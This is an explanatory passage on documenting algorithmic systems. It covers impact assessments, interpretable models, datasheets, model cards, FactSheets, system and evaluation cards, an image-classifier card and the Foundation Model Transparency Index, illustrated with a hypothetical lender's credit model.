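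The file might instead show that the team had found more intuitive features that predicted default equally well but would have been extremely expensive to collect. Selbst and Barocas are less sure about this defence. They think courts would probably have to decide case by case how much expense can excuse a disparity.

Records could help the applicants too. Plaintiffs in disparate impact cases often struggle to identify a fairer alternative, and the file would list the ones the team had considered. But the file helps only if it is complete. Suppose the team had also tried using rent payments, got a ratio of 0.85 with equally good predictions, and left that test out of the file. The court would see an improvement from 0.60 to 0.75 and never learn that the lender had passed over a fairer option.

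In 2018 it was reasonable to assume that the applicants could bring this lawsuit. According to the National Consumer Law Center, the federal lending rules had included an "effects test", which covers disparate impact, since 1977. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2026 rule removed the test. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* predicted that state attorneys general or consumer groups would probably sue over the change, and noted that some states, such as California, Massachusetts and New Jersey, still have strict state laws. The engineer might therefore still have to explain herself in some states. Elsewhere, plaintiffs might never see the lender's records, however thorough they are.

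### Public statements and private files

Selbst and Barocas discuss two ways of getting records to people who can judge them. One is to publish an impact assessment, modelled on the environmental impact statements that the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires of US federal agencies. An agency planning a road, for example, would have to describe the alternatives, including not building it, and the likely effects of each. It would publish a draft, invite comments and respond to them in the final version.

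An impact assessment for a credit model would similarly describe the target variable, the data, the features, and which options the developers rejected and why. The AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* proposed something like this for public agencies, to help affected communities evaluate the claims made for a system and decide where, if anywhere, its use was acceptable.

The other way is to keep the file private until someone with authority asks for it. Under the GDPR, an organisation must assess any data processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. It does not have to publish the assessment, though officials encourage publishing a summary. If the assessment indicates a high risk, the organisation must consult the data protection authority. In the US, a lawsuit could force an organisation to disclose the file, because each side can demand documents from the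 other and question its witnesses under oath.

A public statement lets people object before the system harms anyone. A lawsuit comes afterwards, and only if somebody suspects that something is wrong. In the social media example, the applicants learned of the disparity from journalists, not from the lender's records. But a lawyer who can cross-examine the engineer will probably learn more from her than a member of the public who sends in a comment. Talia Gillis and Josh Simons, whom Strandburg discusses, argue that institutions should justify their design choices to regulators or other public bodies with real powers, rather than to individuals.

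Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, came to favour something closer to the European approach for private companies. He reasoned that companies would resist publication and write more vaguely if competitors could read their assessments. Comment procedures are also slow, and community groups often lack the technical and legal knowledge to use them. But if only the company and the regulator see an assessment, the regulator is more likely to come to serve the industry it oversees. Selbst suggested that regulators could publish reports on what they learn from the unpublished assessments.

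### Whether simple models would be enough

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) proposes a more direct remedy, which is to use models that people can understand instead of complex ones that come with a separate explanation. She argues that such an explanation can never be completely faithful, because if it were, nobody would need the original model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the reader can't tell which cases those are.

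An explanation can even match a model's predictions while giving the wrong reasons for them. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data Rudin has studied. A second model, built to explain the first, could imitate its predictions fairly well by using race. The explanation would then be that a defendant was high risk because he was Black, although the original model had no data on race. Rudin thinks ProPublica made a version of this mistake when it fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

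Rudin gives the example of a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes, yet predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file. A judge could check the three rules in a few seconds and would see that they leave out the seriousness of the current crime. According to Rudin, COMPAS leaves it out too, and many judges may not know that.

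Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy requires complexity, at least when the data consist of meaningful features such as age or income. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the models improved the predictions much more, because it helped the team find mistakes in the data and in its own assumptions.

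If she is right, the claim that machine learning is most valuable where intuition fails applies to fewer decisions than Selbst and Barocas suggest. But the evidence is mixed. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) describes a 2015 comparison of 41 credit-scoring methods in which combinations of many models consistently did better. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, these combinations ranked the two correctly three to five more times in every hundred. That difference would matter to a large lender and to the applicants it would otherwise have misjudged.

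*XNNTab* (2025) compared several methods on seven datasets, measuring accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. The best complex model beat the better of two traditional simple ones by between 0.015 and 0.190. A new kind of neural network, designed to be interpretable, reduced the largest gap to 0.064. The accuracy lost by using a model people can understand therefore depends heavily on the task, and it may be falling.

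Even a model that people can follow may have rules that puzzle them. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) found that models built to be interpretable can still produce patterns that "defy financial intuition" when their features interact. Such models can also become too long to read, as *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) points out. Rudin would prevent some absurd patterns by building common sense into the model, for instance by requiring that a missed payment never raises a credit score. This approach is open to Selbst and Barocas's objection that a strange pattern may be true, and may even reduce a disparity.

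A judge reading Rudin's three rules can see that young defendants get higher scores, but not why the developers chose to predict arrests, which partly reflect where the police patrol, or whether they tried anything else. Rudin's proposal would itself require records. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) summarises it as a rule that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. To prove that, a company would have to show which interpretable models it had tried and how well they worked.

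### What companies will write down

The claim that developers can record their choices is hard to dispute, but they may not do so honestly, since the company being judged writes the file. An analyst who chose a target variable because the data were cheap may write that it was "industry standard". Both reasons could be true, but only the mention of cost would prompt a regulator to ask about the alternatives.

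Lawsuits make this worse because the list of rejected alternatives is the most useful part of the file for a plaintiff, so it is the part a company's lawyers would most like to leave out. A law can punish a company for having no file much more easily than for omitting a test that nobody outside the company knows about. Candid companies would have less to fear if the law protected them from liability, but Selbst warns that such protection can give away too much too easily.

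His 2021 article explains how companies could weaken impact assessments even without meaning to. He draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied how employers responded to discrimination law. The law was vague about what they had to do, so they set up diversity offices and training, and talked more about the benefits of diversity for business than about discrimination. Many of these measures achieved little, but judges came to treat them as evidence that the employer was obeying the law. Ari Waldman has found a similar pattern in privacy law.

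Impact assessments are vulnerable to the same process, because they have to leave a lot to the company's judgement. Canada's government avoids some of this vagueness by giving its departments a questionnaire with many yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. It asks, for example, whether a system will use personal information and who collected the training data. Selbst objects that the answers do not show why anyone made those choices or whether they were reasonable. He would ask developers to describe every source of data, why they used it and what effects they expected. But open-ended questions make it easier for developers to give answers with no substance.

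In the published version of his paper, Selbst expects assessments to improve the design of systems only at organisations "motivated by social obligation rather than mere compliance". He is more hopeful about the assessments' second purpose, which is to teach regulators and the public how companies build these systems. That does not require every company to be candid, because once a number of lenders have described how they choose their data, each further honest description adds less.

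This is plausible for problems that most lenders share. It works less well for misconduct, because the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to describe it. It also does little for the applicant, who needs to know what her own lender did.

Selbst and Barocas thought trade secrets would not be much of an obstacle, since a company can describe its choices without revealing the model. This seems too optimistic. A competitor would pay to know that a lender had spent a year testing social media data and found that they worked. Northpointe would not have wanted its customers to read that three simple rules predicted as well as COMPAS. Rudin doubts anyone could make money from a model that simple. Selbst and Barocas accept that companies may be reluctant to publish their strategy or values, which is one reason they consider private files.

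Impact assessments can also be expensive, especially for a small company. Environmental law partly solves this problem by letting an agency write a much shorter assessment if its project follows practices that regulators have already accepted. Selbst suggests doing the same for algorithms. The saving would give companies a reason to adopt safer designs, but the approach would work only after regulators had learned which designs were safe.

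### When careful work has a harmful result

Selbst and Barocas write that developers can sometimes justify a model by "demonstrating and documenting due care and thoughtfulness". This is reasonable when the question is whether they were negligent, although careful developers can still do harm. As common mistakes become better known, a developer who fails to check for them has less of an excuse, and records would help courts work out what a competent developer does.

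If the developer of the hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had recorded its reasons for predicting medical costs, a reviewer might well have approved them, since they were sensible. With that record, the researchers would have known where to look for the cause of the bias, but they would still have needed to compare patients' health.

Sometimes a system's goal is itself unacceptable. Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin wrote a satirical paper about an algorithm that chooses which elderly people to grind into food. In the paper, they check the algorithm for fairness, accountability and transparency, and improve it until it passes. Selbst uses the example to show what happens when an assessment covers only the questions its designers thought of. It also shows a limit of documentation, because a thorough record of how the developers avoided bias would not justify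 the project.

US environmental law has a related weakness. Congress gave the National Environmental Policy Act ambitious goals, but the Supreme Court held in 1980 that the duties the Act places on agencies are essentially procedural. An agency that has properly studied the damage a project will do can generally go ahead with it. Selbst therefore wants any law on algorithmic impact assessments to set some minimum standards for results, in terms specific enough that a court can't ignore them. He concedes that the more a law relies on fixed standards, the more companies will aim only to meet them.

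Selbst and Barocas claim that documentation will reduce the number of cases reviewers cannot judge. They say that some models will still "both defy intuition and resist normative clarity", meaning that even a reviewer who has read the whole file will not know what to think. Selbst added in 2021 that assessments are probably not effective enough to be the final word, and that some areas, such as facial recognition, may need stricter rules straight away. He also acknowledged that if legislators pass only one law on the subject, a law that merely requires assessments could prevent a stronger one.

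### Developers and buyers

Records could also be useful to people who are not judging the developer, starting with the developers themselves. An analyst who had to justify the hypothetical lender's definition of default might notice that it includes people who pay late but always pay. Changing the definition before building the model would take an afternoon, but if the lender had already trained, tested and introduced the model, it would have to repeat much of that work. This is why Selbst wants companies to start their assessments early, while changes are still practical.

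The benefit depends on who writes the documentation and when. If a compliance officer fills in the form the week before launch, the analyst learns nothing from it, and the officer will be looking for reasons to approve what already exists. Even an analyst who notices a problem needs a manager who will let her fix it. Michael Madaio and colleagues, whose interviews Selbst cites, found that work on fairness at technology companies often depended on a few committed individuals. Experiments would be needed to test whether documenting their choices changes what developers do.

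For buyers, the problem is that the seller knows much more than they do. The lender that bought an assistant to rate applicants' incomes cannot tell from a demonstration whether the vendor tested it on seasonal workers. Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, also cited by Selbst, found that most public agencies that buy machine learning systems have no say in their design and may know nothing about it. Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman asked a number of governments for records about the algorithms they used, and only Allegheny County in Pennsylvania responded fully. Brauneis and Goodman recommend that governments create such records themselves or require their vendors to do so.

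A buyer that can refuse to sign has more influence over a vendor than a rejected applicant does, but it will use that influence for its own purposes. The lender wants to know whether the income ratings help it avoid defaults, and it may not care that they are unfair to seasonal workers if it has plenty of other customers. It might even prefer not to ask, since a warning in its files could count against it in court. A small lender may also have to accept whatever a large vendor offers.

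Vendors have little reason to disclose their tools' flaws as long as their competitors do not. A vendor that admits its tool makes mistakes with applicants who have irregular incomes may lose the sale to one that never checked. The lender could avoid being misled this way by asking both vendors the same questions, including whether they had tested their tools on people like its own applicants.

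## What datasheets, model cards and system cards record

Since 2018, researchers and companies have published standard lists of questions about AI products, mostly for developers to answer. A lender could use these lists to ask two vendors the same questions. A datasheet covers a dataset, a model card covers a trained model, and a factsheet or system card covers a whole product. Newer proposals cover the tests that developers run.

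Suppose the invented lender is still deciding whether to buy the assistant that rates how steady an applicant's income looks. It could learn from a datasheet whose bank statements the vendor used to adapt the assistant, but not how often the ratings are wrong. A model card would contain an error rate, but probably nothing about the overworked loan officer who accepts every rating the assistant gives. A system card could also cover the loan officer, but the lender might still not know what the vendor's tests had measured. None of these documents would explain an individual applicant's rating, because they all describe how a product behaves across many cases.

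*Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence* (Arnold, Yesilbas and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 39 studies that proposed such documents. About 41% of the proposals concerned data, 37% models and 19% whole systems. Developers made up 61% of the intended readers and end users only 11%, so few of the proposals were meant for people such as rejected loan applicants.

### Datasheets and other records of data

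Manufacturers of electronic components supply a datasheet with each part, listing its operating limits, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed the same for the data behind AI models. Their questions fall into seven sections, which roughly follow the life of a dataset. The lender might answer some of them like this:

| Section | Sample question, shortened | The lender's answer |
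|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did you create the dataset? | To predict which applicants for personal loans will default |
| Composition | Is it a sample of something larger, and is it representative? | It covers 100,000 loans we approved. We have no outcomes for people we refused |
| Collection | Did the people concerned consent? | They agreed to a credit check. We did not ask about training a model |
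| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Did you keep the raw data? | Yes, with every payment date, so a later team could define default differently |
| Uses | Which tasks should nobody use it for? | Predicting default on mortgages |
| Distribution | Will anyone outside the organisation get it? | No |
| Maintenance | Will you update it? | Every January |

An analyst would learn of the biggest gap in the lender's records from the answer about composition. Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. They worded the questions to discourage a simple yes or no, and they oppose automating the answers because writing them is supposed to make people think.

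The researchers spent about a year revising the list of questions, partly by testing it with product teams at two large US technology companies. An early version had a separate section on legal and ethical matters, but teams tended to avoid those questions when they were grouped together, so the researchers spread them through the other sections. On advice from outside lawyers, they also replaced direct questions about compliance with factual ones that would elicit the same information. Companies were evidently wary of putting legal judgements in writing, even in a voluntary document.

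A datasheet records less about choices than Selbst and Barocas would want. It describes the label attached to each example, which for the lender is whether the borrower defaulted, but Gebru and colleagues do not ask why the creators chose that label over another. They also concede that nobody can foresee every use of a dataset, and that finding bias often requires information about people's race or sex that the creators do not have. If the data came from public websites, the creators may have no way to get that information.

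*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that, in the documentation of shared datasets, the sections on uses were the fullest and those on collection and processing were among the thinnest. A reader who suspects that an earlier loan officer's prejudice has entered the records would need the sections on collection and processing.

Two other formats appeared at about the same time. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman's data statements describe the people whose speech or writing a language dataset represents, so that a developer can notice, for instance, that a system trained on one population is about to be used for another. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) takes its idea from food packaging. Its prototype has seven modules. Only the first is compulsory, and it lists basic facts such as the file's size, licence and share of missing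 values.

Software can produce parts of the nutrition label automatically. One module compares a column in the dataset with outside figures such as census data. If the lender ran it on applicants' postcodes, it might find a strong correlation with race, an early warning that postcode could act as a proxy for race. A program can find correlations that analysts didn't think to look for, but it can't determine why anyone collected the data. The prototype handled only tables of fewer than 10,000 rows, and the lender's file is ten times that size.

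### Model cards

A clean dataset can still produce a bad model. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with every model they release. They presented the paper at a conference in January 2019.

The model card template by Mitchell and colleagues has nine sections. The first gives basic details, such as who built the model, when, and which version it is. The second lists the intended uses and users, as well as uses the developer advises against, which they compare to warning labels on toys. The third section, "factors", lists whatever might make the model work better or worse. For a model that recognises faces, this could be the person's skin type, the camera or the lighting. Developers also have to say which factors they tested and explain why they left out any they considered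 relevant.

In the metrics section, the developer has to say which performance measures it reports, why it chose them and, if the model has a cut-off, why it set the cut-off there. The lender would have to explain why it chose 10%. Sections on the test data and the training data follow, then the results, ethical considerations and any remaining warnings. The ethical section has prompts about sensitive data, possible harms and what the developer did to reduce them. The card has no prompt for why the developer chose the target variable, so a card for the hospital software that predicted costs instead of health could have been complete without mentioning the decision behind the software's bias.

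Mitchell and colleagues filled in two model cards as examples. One was for Perspective API's toxicity model, which scores how likely people are to find a comment rude or disrespectful. The card compares the first version with the fifth. The first performed poorly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", as some users had already discovered. The fifth performed much more evenly across such words. A buyer with only the later results would not know about the earlier fault, and one relying on an old card would misjudge the current model, so the researchers want a new card with each release.

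The other card was for a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. Its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The card also records that its makers could not test the model by race or skin type because the photographs had no labels for either, though researchers had already found that face software often fails on darker skin. Disclosing this gap helps a buyer, who can then run the missing test.

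### How an average can hide a group

The model card's main innovation was to break results down by group. Suppose the lender's staff review 10,000 past applications by hand, record whether each applicant's income was steady, and compare their findings with the assistant's ratings.

| | Applicants tested | Wrong ratings | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9,000 | 450 | 5% |
| Group B | 1,000 | 250 | 25% |
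| Total | 10,000 | 700 | 7% |

If an assistant wrongly rates 5% of people in group A and 25% of people in group B, and nine in ten of the people tested belong to group A, its vendor could truthfully advertise that it is right 93% of the time. That average is close to group A's figure because group A makes up most of the test, so it is of little use to a buyer whose customers are a different mix. A lender with half its customers from each group could expect an error rate of 15% from the same software.

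The table does not show which kind of error the assistant makes more often. If it wrongly rates 240 members of group B as unsteady and only 10 as steady, most of its mistakes will count against them. If the numbers were reversed, most of the mistakes would help them get loans, including some they could not repay. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each kind of error separately and saying which kind the developer tried hardest to avoid.

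"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also calls for results for combinations of groups, and uses a 1976 lawsuit to explain why. Emma DeGraffenreid and other plaintiffs accused General Motors of refusing to hire Black women. The judges pointed out that the company hired both women and Black people. But the women it hired were white and worked as secretaries, and the Black people it hired were men and worked in the factories, so looking at sex and race separately did not reveal the absence of Black women.

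Results for smaller groups are less certain. With 250 errors among 1,000 people, the true error rate for group B is probably between 22% and 28%. If the test included only 20 women over 60 from group B and the assistant got 5 of them wrong, the measured rate would also be 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 47%. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to report this uncertainty. Without it, a reader could misjudge whether a high error rate in a small group is due to discrimination or chance.

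### FactSheets for a whole service

The lender would be buying the assistant as a complete service, with software that reads scanned bank statements, a language model that interprets them and a screen that displays the rating. In *FactSheets*, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018), researchers at IBM, which sells such services, proposed a document for a complete service of this kind. They pointed out that the buyers are often software developers who know less about machine learning than the people who built the product.

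The proposal covers the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and origins. A buyer would learn how the supplier built and trained the service, which situations the supplier tested, and how the service may respond in others. The lender, for example, could ask how it may respond to statements from a foreign bank. Performance includes speed as well as accuracy. Safety includes fairness, the supplier's ability to explain results, and how well the service performs when new cases differ from the training data. Security includes resistance to deliberate attempts to fool the service.

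The IBM researchers argue that a system can be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. In a loan system, for example, the scanning software might misread one page in a hundred, which sounds acceptable, and the language model might sensibly treat a month without pay as a warning sign. Together, they could cause a loan to be rejected because a payslip was smudged. Separate model cards for the two parts would not show this risk.

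IBM researchers modeled FactSheets on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a standard. The supplier usually runs the tests itself, though American law requires an approved laboratory to test children's products. The researchers thought compulsory outside testing might stifle a young industry, and they proposed that FactSheets be voluntary at first. But they did not want suppliers to pick whichever tests made their products look good. They hoped precise standards for each test would let buyers repeat it and check the result.

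### A card for the lender's own system

The lender decides to buy the assistant and writes a short card for its whole credit system. The card mostly follows Mitchell and colleagues' template, but it also gives the reason for the choice of target variable and includes a line about the lender's staff.

| The lender's entry | Problem it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Use:** A model scores everyone who applies for a personal loan. A loan officer can override the score. | Secrecy about the system's existence | How often officers override it |
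| **Target:** Falling ninety days behind within two years. We had complete records of this, but not of the profit on each loan. | A badly chosen target | Whether late payers who always pay should count as defaulting |
| **Training data:** 80,000 approved loans, of which 76,000 went to group A and 4,000 to group B. | Unrepresentative examples | How refused applicants would have done |
| **Features:** Income, debts, years in current job, missed payments, and the assistant's income rating. | Secrecy about the method; coarse features; proxies | Whether the features together reveal an applicant's group |
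| **Cut-off:** 10%, above which we expect to lose money. In testing, it would have refused 3,100 borrowers who repaid. | A hidden policy choice | Whether the lender should accept less profit to refuse fewer good borrowers |
| **Income rating:** Wrong for 5% of group A and 25% of group B. | Unequal errors | Why the assistant does worse for group B |
| **Type of model:** 500 branching rules, whose results the computer adds together. | Little, except to warn readers of inscrutability | How the rules combine in any one case |
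| **Warning:** We have not tested seasonal workers separately. | Use beyond what the tests support | How the system treats them |

The card mainly reduces secrecy. It also helps readers without technical training, who can understand that 25% is worse than 5% without reading code. It does not make the 500 rules easier to follow, and it would not justify using a nonintuitive feature such as whether the applicant buys pears.

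As Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, the value of a card also depends on its author's integrity, and they recommend using it alongside outside audits.

An applicant from group B who read the card would learn that the lender admits to getting one in four of these ratings wrong, though she would not find her own score of 12%. The error rate would give her a good reason to ask a loan officer to check her bank statements by hand, and she would not have learned it from a refusal letter that gave "unsteady income" as the reason.

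### System cards for general-purpose models

Companies that develop large language models usually publish a report with each major release. Many call it a system card, though some researchers use that term for any document about a complete AI system and its setting. These reports can exceed a hundred pages. OpenAI (2026) keeps its reports and safety evaluations on a website called the Deployment Safety Hub.

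Much of a typical system card covers risks that hardly arise with a smile detector. The company may report whether the model could help someone break into a computer network or make a weapon, and whether it deceives the people who use it. The card may also describe safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests and running other software to catch misuse, and how well they withstood attempts to bypass them. The 2019 model card template has room for risks under ethical considerations, but no separate section for safety tests.

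Other parts of the model card fit general-purpose models badly. A smile detector has one task, so its developer can count its mistakes and compare them by age or sex. A language model can be used for tasks as different as writing poems and rating incomes, so it has no single error rate to break down, and its developer can't test every use that customers will invent. Developers can test for bias in sample tasks, but the studies of CV screening showed that a small change in the setting can bring back a bias that had seemed to be gone.

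Detail on training data is thin. A system card may describe the data in only a few sentences, naming broad categories such as public web pages, licensed material and text written by other models. Mitchell and colleagues allowed for proprietary data but still wanted basic figures on how different groups were represented. A developer may not have those figures for text gathered from across the web. Worth and colleagues also found too little detail on training data in the systems they examined.

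Such a card could help the assistant's vendor decide whether the language model is secure enough to use. It would be less useful to the lender, because it would not cover the scanning software or the vendor's instructions to the model, and its tests would probably not include irregular incomes. The lender would still need something like a FactSheet from the vendor.

### Documenting the tests

The results in a system card are hard to interpret without knowing how the company got them. A language model's score on the same questions can change considerably if testers reword the prompt or add a few solved examples at the start. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, reviewed 68 papers on how developers report their tests. Readers often could not repeat a test, could not find or understand the results, or had no clear way to challenge them.

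Dhar and colleagues propose a short summary of everything a developer has tested a model on. For each ability, it gives the benchmark (a standard set of test questions), the score, the scoring method and the type of prompt. It also lists the languages tested, the results of safety tests and any risk assessment by outsiders. The developer should also provide a form for disputing the claims, name the team that will answer, and publish a timetable for its replies. This process would bring the document closer to accountability as Bovens defines it, since someone would have a duty to respond.

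Model cards have been filled in for three existing models, including two small ones, OLMo 2 and Qwen3-4B-Base. OLMo 2, an open model, scored 85.1 on a set of school mathematics problems after seeing eight solved examples and writing out its reasoning. A company that gives it no examples may not get the same score. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base lists 11 tests of ability but gives no scoring method for six of them, and its space for safety tests is empty. Neither card includes an outside risk assessment. The EU's AI Act requires safety testing for the most powerful general-purpose models, but these are much smaller.

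Even if a developer states precisely which benchmark was used, it may not measure what its name suggests. Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Eval Factsheets*, point out that two tests of "reasoning" may define the word in incompatible ways. The researchers, who work at Meta, designed a 27-item questionnaire for test creators. An Eval Factsheet describes a single test, unlike an EvalCard, which summarises one model's results on many tests.

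The questions for a test's creators cover five areas: who made the test and why, what it is meant to measure, where its questions and answers came from, how the scoring works, and how trustworthy the results are. The creators say whether people, a fixed rule or another AI model judged the answers. They also consider whether models might have seen the test questions during training, in which case a high score could reflect memory more than ability.

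Suppose the lender's vendor claims a score of 94% on a test of "income understanding". An Eval Factsheet might show that a language model invented the bank statements used in the test, all with a regular monthly salary, and also wrote the correct answers. The score could be accurate without measuring how well the system works for builders or seasonal workers. A model card does not prevent this problem, because Mitchell and colleagues ask developers which data they used for testing and why, but give them no structured way to describe the test itself. Bordes and colleagues also note that a test designed to help engineers improve a model may be a poor guide to whether the model is ready for use.

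### OpenAI's card for an image classifier

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI published a model card that closely follows the 2019 idea. It covers a classifier, a model that sorts images into categories, which OpenAI built to detect child sexual abuse material. Online services already compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. This method can't find new images, so services also use classifiers to estimate whether a new image shows abuse. ROOST, which makes free online-safety software, added OpenAI's classifier to its product Coop at launch. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), no developer had published a card for such a classifier before.

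OpenAI offers the classifier free to organisations it has approved. It developed the tool with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the US system for reporting child sexual abuse material. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images uploaded by users, the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many that showed abuse. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 of them showed abuse, the new one would flag 520 to find roughly the same 200, which would cut the number of harmless images to review from 800 to about 320.

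Companies that tried the classifier early reported their own results. Reviewers at fal confirmed that 72% of the images it flagged with high confidence were previously unknown abuse material. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. These figures aren't comparable, because fal measured the share of flagged images that were abusive, while SafetyKit measured the share of abusive cases that the classifier caught.

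The card's most important figures are its results by group. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups listed. It missed 38.7% of the images in the first group and 9.7% to 15.5% in the others, so an image of a Black child was roughly two and a half to four times as likely to go undetected. If the test images resemble real ones, Black children would be less protected. A single overall figure would have hidden this difference, just as the 7% average hid group B.

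The card does not establish why the gap exists. Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the causes and show improvement. They add that OpenAI depends on other organisations for its data, so fixing the problem may not be up to OpenAI alone. They also note that greater transparency has led to less racial bias in other kinds of image recognition.

They argue that the published results help organisations that use the classifier decide how confident it must be before it flags an image, and when a person should take over. A service worried about the missed images could lower the confidence threshold to catch more abuse, but its reviewers would then have more false alarms to check.

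The card also explains why results in testing can differ from results on a real service. Suppose a classifier catches 85% of abuse images and wrongly flags 1% of all others. In a test set of 1,000 images, half of them showing abuse, it would flag 425 correctly and 5 wrongly, so about 99% of its flags would be right. On a website that receives 100,000 images, 100 of them showing abuse, it would flag 85 correctly and 999 wrongly, so only about 8% of its flags would be right. A small company that planned its staffing around the first figure would have too few staff.

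How a developer trains a classifier also affects what the classifier misses. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that some developers train on real abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with software that estimates age. The second method avoids handling material that is usually illegal to possess, but it can miss abuse if the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. OpenAI used data from past cases. Access to that data is tightly controlled, so outsiders could not inspect the images and users have to rely on the card's description of them.

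ROOST also credits the card for recording that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. A service that mostly hosts video would therefore know to run its own tests before using the classifier.

The praise comes partly from insiders. One of Rodriguez's co-authors, Camille François, works at ROOST, and another, Margaret Mitchell, led the original paper on model cards. But the group results reflect badly on OpenAI's product, and a company that wanted only good publicity would have left them out.

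OpenAI's competitors have published nothing comparable, so a service put off by the 61.3% can't tell whether another classifier would do better. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that other classifiers have similar biases, but a company that publishes such results risks criticism and perhaps legal liability. ROOST has begun independent research into the accuracy of these tools. It has also given every outside tool in Coop a space for a model card, even if the developer leaves all the fields empty.

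## Whether the documents are complete, accurate and used

A buyer can see that a blank model card discloses nothing, but a card with text in every field is harder to judge. It may omit the results the buyer most needs or contain wrong figures, and even a complete and accurate card achieves nothing if nobody reads it. Completeness is easier to study than accuracy or use, because an outsider can compare published documents with a checklist. To judge accuracy, researchers need evidence besides the document, and to learn how people use it, they have to watch or interview them.

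### How much companies disclose

In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) defined a checklist of 100 indicators for developers of general-purpose models, also called foundation models. Each indicator is a piece of information that a developer could publish, such as the size of its training data or the results of its risk tests. The researchers scored ten developers on what was already public and let the companies dispute the scores before publication. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), they asked 19 developers to submit reports, and 14 did. Much of the rise in scores that year came from information that companies first made public in those reports.

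*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers. Seven of them sent reports. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers collected public information with help from AI agents, whose findings they checked by hand.

| Edition | Developers scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
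| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The average fell by 17 points in 2025, but part of the fall may come from changes to the Index. The researchers replaced many indicators and added new ones, for example on how developers acquire data and how customers use the models, so the 2024 and 2025 averages do not measure quite the same thing. They also scored four developers for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which each got only 14. Without those two, the average would have been about 45.5, still well below the 2024 average of 58.

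Some companies plainly disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024. In 2024, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI lost 14. Mistral lost 37, but it had sent the researchers a report in 2024 and none in 2025. Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost six points or fewer, which the new indicators alone might explain.

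IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history. It sells mainly to other businesses, as do Writer and AI21 Labs, which had the next highest scores. That fits the idea that buyers can get information from developers more easily than the public can, though three companies are not much evidence. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but see little benefit in a high one.

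Releasing a model for anyone to download does not guarantee good documentation. Two developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are among the most influential, averaged 30.

Across the 13 companies, the biggest gaps were in training data, the computing power used in training, and what happens after release, including who uses a model and how it affects the economy. Companies published plenty of test results, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so a buyer can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorization.

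The Index covers a few large companies. Smaller developers, who share models on websites such as Hugging Face, write much of the existing documentation. Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 model cards from that site in 2024. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, a review of research by Winecoff and Bogen (2024), reports that fewer than 30% of the cards contained any evaluation results. Without results, readers cannot tell from a card whether a model works worse for one group. Many cards also left out the model's limitations and the uses it was unsuitable for.

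### What the scores miss

A transparency score counts disclosures. In the Index, a developer earns as much for publishing an organisation chart as for publishing its risk tests, but a lender choosing a model would care far more about the tests. Two developers with the same score may therefore have disclosed very different things.

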